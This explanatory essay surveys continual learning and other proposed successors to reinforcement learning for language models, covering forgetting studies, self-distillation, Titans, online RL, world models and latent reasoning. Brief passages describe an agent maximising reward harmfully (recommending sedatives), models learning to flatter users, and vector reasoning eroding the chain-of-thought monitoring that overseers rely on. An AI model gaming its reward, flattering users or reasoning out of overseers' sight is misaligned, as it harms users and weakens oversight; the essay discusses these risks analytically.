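Catastrophic forgetting is the sudden loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 1. For the old task, the input (1, 1) should give 2, and it does. For a new task, the input (1, 0) should give 3. Training on the new example raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is 0. The model now gets the new task right, but the old input gives 4 instead of 2.

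The model could have handled both tasks. Weights of 3 and −1 give 3 for the new input and 2 for the old one. Training did not find these weights because nothing in the new data penalised mistakes on the old task. A language model spreads its knowledge over billions of shared weights, so an update meant to improve one ability can worsen many others.

The obvious remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. In the simplified theory of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), a model trained to imitate only new data eventually loses the old behaviour completely. If a share λ of the training samples is old, the model keeps a share λ of the old behaviour. Replay requires the developer to keep suitable old data and pay to train on it again.

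Developers can also freeze the model and train a small set of added weights, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *Transformer* compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, because it works for small changes but can't teach the model an entirely different subject.

### The case for learning on the job

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that the most valuable training data appears only after a model is released, when users reveal what they want from it, how their organisations work and which mistakes it tends to make. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's compute goes to serving users, and says this compute currently does almost nothing to improve the model.

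The argument builds on his doubts about tasks that developers can't repeat thousands of times. If experience of running a company or an election campaign is scarce, a model has to learn a lot from each case, and that learning is wasted if it disappears when the session ends. He also thinks that compressing experience into weights helps people to generalise, and that storing a complete record would not.

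Ilya Sutskever agreed on Patel's podcast that the lack of continual learning is a serious problem, according to Transformer. He also considers poor generalisation one of the most basic faults of current models, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). These problems are separate, because a model could store every experience permanently and still draw the wrong lessons from it.

Much of Patel's argument supports updating a model's weights from its experience, but doesn't require the updates to happen during use. Weekly retraining on usage data would recover most of the information he says companies waste, provided users allow it and the model can learn from data nobody has scored.

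### The case for longer context and more RL

Patel also sets out the opposing view. Models need perhaps a million times as much data as people do, but a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users care about how well the model learns within a session, and RL has been improving that. If a new employee needs six months of experience to become productive, a model could hold that experience in its context window.

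This is less far-fetched than it sounds. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read 15 million words, or roughly 20 million tokens, in 125 working days. That is 10 to 20 times the capacity of the largest context windows Transformer mentions, which hold 1 to 2 million tokens. But an agent produces far more text than a person reads. If it produced a million tokens per 93-minute software task, in line with Lambert's guess for Microsoft AI's longer attempts, it would produce about 650 million tokens in six months of full working days. The agent would have to summarise most of its experience, and it might leave out details it later needs.

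A model needs more memory as its context grows, and Patel doubts that companies can keep adding memory for every user. Models also tend to perform worse as the context gets longer. More RL on long tasks could reduce this problem, but such training is already hard because it needs so much compute and feedback.

Lambert expects that scaling current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. In August 2025, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", but he didn't describe the evidence. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

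By early December 2026, there was little public evidence that Douglas's prediction had come true. Patel still described the problem as unsolved in June, and a November paper by Joshi and colleagues calls forgetting a central challenge in adapting language models. Trajectory's customers retrain their models in rounds rather than continuously. METR found that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its released ones, so the company may have made progress it hasn't published. The word "satisfying" in Douglas's prediction is also vague enough that someone content with good notes and a long context window could claim the prediction came true.

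### Why RL forgets less than imitation

Any method that changes the weights has to limit forgetting, and RL seems to have an advantage here. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, trying dozens of settings for both GRPO and imitation. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. Models trained with GRPO improved at their new task with little change in their benchmark scores, while those trained by imitation scored substantially worse on the benchmarks as they improved, especially after training on maths.

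Their explanation is that RL finds a solution close to what the model already does. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the base model gives answer A 40% of the time, answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer 50% of the time. In the idealised case the paper analyses, RL removes the wrong answers and keeps A and B in their original ratio, so the model ends at 80% A and 20% B. A model trained to imitate an expert who always writes B ends at 100% B. Both models are always right, but the RL model's reverse KL divergence from the base model is 0.69, while the imitating model's is 2.30.

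To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. The divergence between the trained and original networks on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. This figure uses the opposite direction of the divergence, which predicted forgetting slightly better. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%. When the small network imitated correct answers chosen to be as close as possible to its own, it forgot even less than with RL. An RL method that learned only from successes also forgot little, so the protection comes from practising on the model's own attempts and doesn't depend on penalising failures.

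RL needs occasional successes to reward, so it can't easily teach a model new facts, such as which towns a recent earthquake damaged. The model has to get those facts from an external source.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that RL caused Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to forget less than imitation did, and showed that the penalty for drifting from the original model was not the main reason. Having the model generate new training answers at the start of each pass through the data was enough to reduce forgetting substantially during imitation. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), further RL on models distilled from R1 caused a negligible loss of instruction-following ability.

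The explanation has held up less well than the finding. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that greater divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each comparison covered only six models. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL-trained model kept more of its old ability than the imitation-trained model did, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's.

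A more serious challenge concerns how researchers tune imitation. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated earlier experiments with a lower learning rate (the size of each update) and smaller batches. On a tool-use task, the model scored 1.0 points lower on the new task but kept 9.3 points more of its old abilities. They also reran the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting from imitation. With better settings, imitation matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting.

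This shows that a single badly tuned run can exaggerate RL's advantage, but it doesn't fully answer *RL's Razor*, which had already compared the best trade-offs each method achieved across many settings. Cheng and colleagues attribute Gemma's broader losses after imitation to its poorer match with the Qwen model that wrote the examples. In their experiments, Qwen lost tool-calling skill after RL, so practising on its own attempts doesn't completely protect a model from such losses.

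### Turning context into weights

Self-distillation trains a model on its own attempts, as RL does, but also draws on outside information. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains a question and an expert's answer to it, while the student's contains only the question. Training then works as in other on-policy distillation, except that the teacher's only advantage over the student is having the expert's answer in its prompt.

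The method needs a model that can make good use of an example. On a set of tool-use problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% without help and 100% with the expert's answer in its prompt. To check whether the model was just copying the answer, the researchers read 50 of its chains of thought, and they found valid reasoning in all of them. The model with the answer in its prompt, which serves as the teacher, also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained by imitation did, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

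Shenfeld and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to RL with an inferred reward. For question x, expert example c and student answer y, the reward is

r = log π(y|x, c) − log π(y|x).

An answer earns a positive reward if seeing the example would have made the model more likely to write that answer. This method doesn't need an answer key or a grader, so it could help with the many kinds of work that have good examples but no reliable test.

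In their experiments, one model learned chemistry, tool use and medical questions in turn and kept its earlier skills, while a model trained by imitation got worse at each skill when it started learning the next. Joshi and colleagues reproduced this contrast for chemistry and tool use, then showed that imitation with gentler training settings could also learn both in sequence. The table shows their results after they tuned both methods jointly for new learning and retention. The losses are averages over nine kinds of ability, such as coding, general knowledge and refusing harmful requests.

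| New task | Method | Gain on new task | Loss of old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | Imitation | 34.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Chemistry questions | Self-distillation | 37.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Tool use | Imitation | 28.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Tool use | Self-distillation | 28.5 points | 2.1 points |
| US bar exam | Imitation | 23.3 points | 9.9 points |
| US bar exam | Self-distillation | 26.7 points | 5.4 points |

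Self-distillation was clearly better only on the bar exam, where it learned more and forgot less. With forgetting limited to 3 points, it gained 18.5 points, compared with 7.3 for imitation. It also worked across a wider range of learning rates, which helps a company that retrains often and can't tune every run. But it can also cause severe forgetting if the developer considers only performance on the new task. *iSDFT* (2026) attributes part of this risk to training the student to match the teacher fully, and proposes a target that uses only part of the teacher's extra information.

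The same approach can teach facts if the teacher has a document in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model could not have read in pretraining. They report that it again beat imitation. All these tests involved small models and at most a few new tasks, while a deployed model would have to absorb thousands of updates.

### Weights that change during use

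Test-time training updates some of a model's weights while the model is in use. Google's Titans architecture, from December 2024, puts a small memory module beside a larger core model whose weights stay fixed. The module updates itself whenever it predicts the text incorrectly.

In the simplest version, the weight changes in proportion to the error. For example, if the module predicts 1 when the target value from the text is 3, an update rate of 0.1 raises its weight by 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2. If it had predicted 2.9, the weight would have risen by only 0.01. Familiar text therefore barely changes the module, leaving more of its limited capacity for new information. Because the core doesn't change, the model keeps its old skills, but it can only learn as much as the module can hold.

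Google followed this in November 2025 with Nested Learning, which treats a network as several learning processes running at different speeds. Some weights change often to absorb recent text, and others change rarely to preserve older knowledge. Transformer describes a similar division in the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex adjusts slowly. It also notes that experimental continual-learning models have been far smaller than anything a company would release. Until someone tests these designs at that size, no one will know whether a leading model would gain more from them than from a longer context window.

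### Learning from users' behaviour

Online RL scores a model's output by what people do with it, a method the code editor Cursor has used. Suppose an editor suggests code as a programmer types. It could give the model a reward of 0.7 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.3 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted would then earn an average reward of 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3, so RL would train the model to make suggestions only when they have more than a 30% chance of being accepted.

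GRPO doesn't fit this setting well because it compares several attempts at the same task, and a real programmer sees only one. The model's developer can instead use a baseline from similar requests by other users, but this makes the signal noisier, so the method needs a lot of data. Telling a 31% acceptance rate from a 30% one by the usual statistical standards would take about 33,000 suggestions from each of two versions of the model. A popular code editor could collect that many quickly, but a company advising on mergers never would.

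User behaviour is also an imperfect measure of quality. A programmer may accept code with a hidden bug, and people may prefer an assistant that flatters them. Like ordinary RL, online RL therefore works best where feedback is quick, plentiful and accurate. It helps much less with the slow, one-off tasks that led Patel to call for continual learning.

### Safe Superintelligence and the August rumours

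Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Sutskever's company, appears not to have released or described a model by early December 2026. It published no research in its first two years, according to 机器之心. *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that SSI gained access to the computing platform in July, but little can be inferred from this about its method.

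The rumours began in early August, when Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at another SSI investor, wrote that he had access to what would be the year's most important new model, but he didn't name the developer. The same day, the commentator Andrew Curran passed on what he called unverified rumours of a breakthrough in continual learning at a laboratory outside the leading group.

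Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) added unnamed experts' claims that SSI's model updates its weights while reading a document. It also quoted a University of Toronto researcher who had tried a model from an anonymous company and said it knew everything he had written in 15 years. A long context window or a good search of his documents could have given the same impression. Nobody has published a test to distinguish these explanations, and the investors behind the most specific claims would benefit from excitement about the company. Baker's date passed without a reported release, and in October Singh still described SSI by its funding and goal.

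### A new technique or RL at another time

The opening section's four criteria separate these methods fairly clearly.

| Method | Training signal | Objective | When learning happens | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and long context | None | None | Weights never change | Mostly unchanged |
| Online RL | Users' behaviour | Higher average score | After release, in rounds | Unchanged |
| Self-distillation | The same model with an example in its prompt | Match the teacher, equivalent to RL with an inferred reward | Whenever the developer has new examples | Unchanged |
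| Titans | The text the model is reading | Better prediction | During use | Added memory module |

Online RL is RL applied after a model's release. Its training signal comes from people, as in RLHF, and the main difference is that these people are doing their own work instead of comparing answers for a developer. Self-distillation gets its signal from a new source, so it counts as a step by the same fairly low standard as RLVR. But its objective is equivalent to RL's, and a company could use it just as easily before release.

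Titans differs most because it changes both the architecture and when the model learns. It learns from errors in predicting text, so it is closer to pretraining done at a different time than to RL. If weight updates during use become the next major technique, the field will have moved from RL back to an older training objective. Notes and long context involve no new training technique, and if they turn out to be enough, weight updates during use may not be needed.

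### Privacy, serving and testing

A company that lets its model learn from users has to decide whether all users share one model. Models can memorise training text closely, as Qwen did with leaked maths problems it was able to complete, so a shared model might reveal one law firm's contracts to another. Keeping a separate model for each customer avoids this risk, but then no customer benefits from the others' experience.

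Serving a separate model for each user is also expensive. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so full copies for a million users would need a million terabytes. LoRA weights of 100 megabytes per user would need only 100 terabytes, but they can't hold large changes. Chips also lose some efficiency when each request needs different weights, because they work efficiently by processing many users' requests at once with the same weights.

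Users can also damage a model that learns from them. Transformer warns that malicious users could teach a model racism if it updated after every piece of feedback, and that even well-meaning users could eventually make it forget its original training. When Joshi and colleagues trained models too aggressively, the models got worse mostly at tasks that required them to write a response, including resisting attempts to get round their safety training. Multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable, so a developer who relied on them could miss the problem.

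The researchers also found no warning sign in the training run. Runs that caused severe forgetting looked much like those that didn't, both in how far the weights moved and in how well the model fitted the new data. A developer therefore has to test the old abilities again after each update. Testing only general knowledge, maths and refusal of harmful requests led to the same choice of settings as running all nine tests. A company that retrains every week could run these three tests each time. If a model changed during every conversation, its developer couldn't test each version and would need to limit the changes in advance, for instance by confining them to a small module that the developer can reset.

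## Other proposed next steps

A model that could update its weights during use would still need something useful to learn from. Some researchers want agents to learn from their own experience with little or no human data. Others want AI systems to predict the physical world, or to reason without writing out their steps. The leading developers can also continue with RL, using longer tasks and more agents working together.

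### Learning from experience

David Silver led RL research at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that agents will soon learn mostly from data they generate by acting. Their rewards would be based on measurements of the world. A health assistant, for example, could earn rewards based on a user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and keep adjusting its advice for months or years.

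Silver and Sutton see R1 as an early sign of this change, but they have several objections to how developers train language models. One is that human judgement limits what RL can discover. An expert who scores a cake recipe can reward only what they expect to taste good, while someone who eats the cake can report whether it tastes good. This is a strong argument against RLHF and rubrics, but a weaker one against RLVR in software, where the tests run the code.

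Training also consists mostly of short episodes. The model learns to do well in the current episode and carries little or nothing over to the next. Silver and Sutton want agents to pursue goals that take years, even when individual steps bring no immediate benefit.

They also worry that models inherit human mistakes. A model trained on the thinking of 1,000 years ago might explain physics in religious terms, and it could correct this only through experiments, not through more practice at reasoning in those terms.

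In June 2026 Sutton went further, arguing that generative AI imitates well but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. His claim is too strong as a description of current training, because RLVR supplies evaluation from outside the model and DeepSeek trained V4 to grade its own answers, though against rubrics.

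#### Simulators and the size of the world

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed also object to the way developers build environments. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every model of it is a rough approximation and needs continual correction. They call this the "big world hypothesis".

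Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. To train it on synthetic data, experts would first have to work out what the data should look like. A drone that learned from experience could generate the right data by flying.

The interviewer, Sonya Huang, replied that some self-driving car companies had done well by training their systems mainly in simulation. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had probably built those simulators, compared them with real driving and fixed the differences. He would rather have the agent build its own simulator and correct it from experience. The same criticism applies to the RL environments that Microsoft AI and Scale AI build, since people still decide what goes into them.

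#### Learning before the result arrives

An agent that pursues a goal for years can't wait years for its first feedback. Silver and Sutton want to revive value functions, which estimate the total future reward from a given situation. In temporal difference learning, which Sutton helped to develop in the 1980s, the agent updates its estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

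Here V(s) is the estimated value of the old situation, V(s′) is that of the new one, and r is any reward received in between. The factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and α sets the size of the update.

Suppose an agent estimates that a negotiation is worth $40,000 before a meeting and $60,000 after it. Nobody has paid anything yet, so r = 0. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the agent raises its estimate for the situation before the meeting by $2,000, to $42,000. It can also treat the $20,000 improvement as evidence that it handled the meeting well, perhaps months before anyone signs a contract.

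Estimating the value of unfinished work would help with slow tasks such as running a business, but only if the estimates are accurate. DeepSeek trained R1 without a value model, partly because the final score is hard to predict from an unfinished chain of thought. Estimating the value of an unfinished business plan could be even harder.

#### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026. Sutton calls current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The company's long-term goal is a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans as it acts and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

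Sutton had described a design called OaK a year earlier. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every part of the system learns continually, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions from its experience. Each weight has its own step size, which the system learns. After an error of 10, a weight with a step size of 0.01 might move by 0.1 and one with a step size of 0.5 by 5. Small step sizes could therefore protect knowledge that rarely changes, while large ones could let the system quickly update knowledge that changes often. Oak Lab's first research post compared a training method called NetworkIDBD with ordinary gradient descent, but Constantin's account includes no figures.

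Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has much more money. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed round ever in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). A British government fund, Sovereign AI (2026), is also an investor. Junhyuk Oh, who runs RL at the company, was one of the first researchers to use AI to discover new RL algorithms. As of September, Kahn reported staff and funding but no research results.

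The two companies differ on pretraining. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of Ineffable's investors, Huang and Lin, describe a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. Javed's complaint is that models stop learning after pretraining, and he has no objection to pretraining itself. Ineffable's plan would therefore replace language models, while the kind of agent Javed describes could start from a pretrained model. Silver and Sutton's 2025 paper is closer to an extension of current RL, since they wrote that existing technology was already a powerful enough foundation.

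#### What the best result required

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, which in 2024 became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then used RL to generate another 100 million by trying proofs in software that checked every step.

AlphaProof used experience to go far beyond a small amount of human data, but it still needed that data and a perfect checker. Silver's earlier AlphaZero learned chess and Go without human games, but it had the exact rules and could play as many games as it needed. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that RL systems of this kind never moved from simulations to open-ended real-world problems.

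The hardest problem for a learner without pretraining is getting its first success. A system that chose tokens at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 would write a particular 20-token program about once in 10¹⁰² attempts. Many programs can solve the same task, but nowhere near enough to make success likely. R1-Zero avoided this problem because it started from V3-Base, which could already solve some of the questions.

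Supporters can reply that Ineffable plans to start its superlearner with elementary motor skills, not programs, and build up from there. At that level, even random movements have visible effects. An agent would also have to learn each skill only once, because its developers could copy the agent. In the interview, Sutton expects people to copy a trained robot and let the copies keep learning instead of training each one from scratch. Ineffable will have to show that an agent can get from motor skills to advanced mathematics in a practical amount of time.

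Another objection is that a system could maximise its reward in harmful ways. A health assistant rewarded for hours of sleep, for example, could recommend sedatives. Silver and Sutton propose a second level of learning, in which feedback from users adjusts how the system combines its measurements into a reward. They accept that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Relying on user feedback also brings back some of the dependence on human judgement that they wanted to escape, though people would now be judging results they had experienced.

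### World models

One of the investors in the Oak Lab interview pointed out that nobody learns to build a rocket by experience alone, because engineers have to imagine the launch before it happens. Sutton agreed that an agent must be able to plan. Planning requires a world model, which predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action.

A world model could predict every pixel of the next video frame, but much of that detail, such as the movement of leaves in the wind, is irrelevant or unpredictable. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the pixel prediction with the smallest average squared error is a faint ball in both places.

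Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, instead proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder f turns each image x into a shorter list of numbers that keeps the important content. A predictor g then tries to predict the next list from the current one. In a version that takes the agent's action a into account, training reduces the error

L = ‖ g(f(xₜ), aₜ) − f(xₜ₊₁) ‖²

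The encoder can leave out the leaves because nothing has to reconstruct them, but it could also leave out everything. If f gave (0, 0) for every image, g could always predict (0, 0), and the error would be zero even though the model had learned nothing. Developers therefore need a safeguard, such as taking the target f(xₜ₊₁) from a separate, slowly changing copy of the encoder.

To plan, the software can encode a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf, and use the predictor to test many sequences of actions. It chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. This could greatly reduce the amount of practice a robot needs. If a real attempt takes ten minutes and a predicted one takes a second, one robot would need about a week to make 1,000 attempts, while the software could predict them in about 17 minutes.

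Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, Meta's video version of the architecture, moved specific objects on command without having seen them before. The robot generalized to new objects, but within a familiar kind of task. Planning with learned world models still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, wants to build more general models that predict the effects of actions, eventually including abstract actions such as launching a product in a new market.

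Longer plans are harder because errors accumulate. If errors are independent, a model that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right. An agent can limit the damage by observing the real result after each action and planning again. This works less well when an early mistake is expensive or takes months to show up, as often happens with business decisions.

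The stronger objection is that language models may not need world models. Transformer points out that language models are getting better at breaking long tasks into steps, though they are still often unreliable. Advocates of world models think language models need a better grasp of cause and effect. Comparing the two on the same long tasks would test this, but world models are tested on tasks such as moving objects with a robot arm, which have almost nothing in common with the software repairs used to test language models.

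LeCun believes that scaling language models won't lead to human-level AI, so he sees JEPA as part of a replacement. World models could also support existing RL. Developers already use them to train self-driving cars, and Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for very large models that simulate the world. An accurate simulator would give RL agents many more environments to train in, including ones that are slow or dangerous in reality. For Sutton and Javed, though, a simulator trained once and never updated would have the same weakness as a handwritten one.

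### Reasoning without written text

A reasoning model has to turn its intermediate results into words. At each position, its layers produce a vector of perhaps 4,096 numbers, which the model uses to choose one token as the input for the next position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that choice carries at most 17 bits. The vector takes up about 65,000 bits at 16 bits per number, though much of that may not be useful information.

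Later positions can still look back at earlier vectors through attention, the transformer's mechanism for combining information from different parts of a text. But the output of the last layer can return to the first only as a written token. Researchers have tried two ways round this. One feeds the final vector straight back in as the next input, so the model can take several steps before it writes a word. The other passes the vector through the same group of layers several times:

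hᵢ₊₁ = B(hᵢ, e),

where e represents the input, B is the repeated group of layers, and hᵢ is the vector after i passes. The model can then do more work on a difficult token without having more parameters.

Silver and Sutton support the general idea. They think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and expect a system that learns from experience to find better ones. They again cite AlphaProof, which proved theorems in a way quite unlike a human mathematician's. But it wrote its proofs in a formal language, so it isn't evidence for reasoning in vectors.

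A fair test has to compare models that use the same amount of computation. Suppose the repeated layers hold 80% of a model's parameters and the model goes through them ten times. Each token then takes about 0.2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 times as much computation as a single pass. The model therefore has to beat a single-pass model that writes 8.2 times as many tokens, or one that is 8.2 times as large. Beating the same model with one pass would show only that extra computation helps, which was already clear from o1. Most published experiments also use models far smaller than the leading ones, so it is unclear whether any advantage would hold in larger models.

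GPT-6 Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes. This is indirect evidence that a leading model can do a lot of useful reasoning inside its network, but it doesn't show whether anything about the architecture was responsible.

Vectors also fit badly with current training methods. GRPO compares different attempts at the same question, which differ because the model chooses tokens at random. A calculation with vectors gives the same result each time, so all 16 attempts might begin with identical reasoning. Developers could add random noise or have the model write an occasional token, but they would have to find an amount that produces useful variety without spoiling the reasoning.

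The loss of reusable text may matter more. Nvidia trained one of Nemotron 3 Ultra's specialists on solutions that DeepSeek's model had written. A different model couldn't directly use DeepSeek's vectors, because each network represents ideas in its own way. Combining vectors with text would keep some of this benefit, and would extend RL on language models, since the model could still learn from scored answers. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret, and developers would lose the readable reasoning that OpenAI now monitors for signs of misbehaviour.

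### Longer tasks and more agents

In the last proposal, developers would keep RL as the training method but give models tasks that take days or weeks, and let several copies work on them together. A lead agent might divide up a job, send the parts to other agents and combine their reports. RL would then reward the whole team for the final result.

Nearly all the leading developers are pursuing longer tasks. METR's estimate of the time horizon rose quickly, from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, though RL on longer tasks was only one of several possible causes of this increase. Older evidence suggests that RL can also teach cooperation. Wojciech Czarnecki, who now leads Ineffable's science team, worked at DeepMind on agents that learned to play capture-the-flag as a team in the video game Quake III, according to Kahn. Like chess, the game gave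 the agents a clear score and unlimited practice.

OpenAI's published figures for o1 show why extra agents need to do more than repeat the same work. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score on AIME 2024 from 74.4% to 83.3%, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.7. On OpenAI's curve for test-time compute, a roughly hundredfold increase raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, which multiplied the odds by 16. If the curve mainly reflects longer chains of thought, one long attempt used the computation much better than many separate ones. The comparison is rough because the two results start from different scores.

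When DeepSeek took a majority vote over GPT-4o's answers, the results barely improved, which supports the same conclusion. Separate attempts help more when something can reliably pick out the best one. Extra submissions greatly raised o1's score in the programming olympiad, where an official grader checked them, but most real work has no such grader.

Cooperating agents can do better than a single agent by dividing the work. Suppose a report requires research on eight companies, at 100,000 tokens each. One agent would have to keep up to 800,000 tokens in its context. Eight agents would need 100,000 each and could finish in about an eighth of the time. They would also save computation, because a standard transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Splitting the text into eight parts would reduce the total from about 320 billion comparisons to 40 billion.

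Those savings depend on whether the parts can be done separately. In a software repair, the right change in one file often depends on what the programmer has just discovered in another. Eight agents would have to keep reading each other's reports, which uses tokens, and the reports can leave out a crucial detail. A single agent can see all its earlier work until its context fills up.

Teams of agents also make RL's shortage of feedback worse. If eight agents write 37,000 tokens each, the team produces 296,000 tokens and receives one pass-or-fail score. If seven work well and one ruins the result, training discourages what all eight did. A developer could rerun the task with one agent replaced and use the change in the score to judge that agent's contribution. Checking all eight this way would take at least eight more runs, bringing the total to at least nine times the original computation.

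The main reply to this objection is that models have kept improving and better methods can get more from the same RL compute. Teams of agents would also spread quickly because they can use existing models, chips and software. But if each improvement needs many times more computation than the last, a method that starts out worse but has a better rate of learning could eventually overtake this approach.

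### How the evidence compares with o1's

When OpenAI announced o1, it showed how far the model outscored the existing GPT-4o on the same exam. It also showed that o1's score was still rising after a roughly hundredfold increase in compute. People could try o1-preview the same day.

Only RL on longer tasks has comparable support, because it is the same method that has steadily improved models for several years. AlphaProof's medal was a major result in a field where software can check every step. A robot using V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects, but that result can't be compared with any language model's score. Results from small models that reason in vectors leave the effect of scale uncertain, and that was the main question OpenAI's curves helped to settle for o1.

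A fairer comparison for the new companies is OpenAI in mid-2023, when the public knew nothing about RLSlow. OpenAI released o1-preview 15 months later. At the same pace, Ineffable would have a release by July 2027, counting from when it raised its money, and Oak Lab by October 2027, counting from when it opened. Both may take longer, because neither started with a model like GPT-4. Their silence in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against their ideas. The $1.1 billion in funding is not evidence that the ideas will work.
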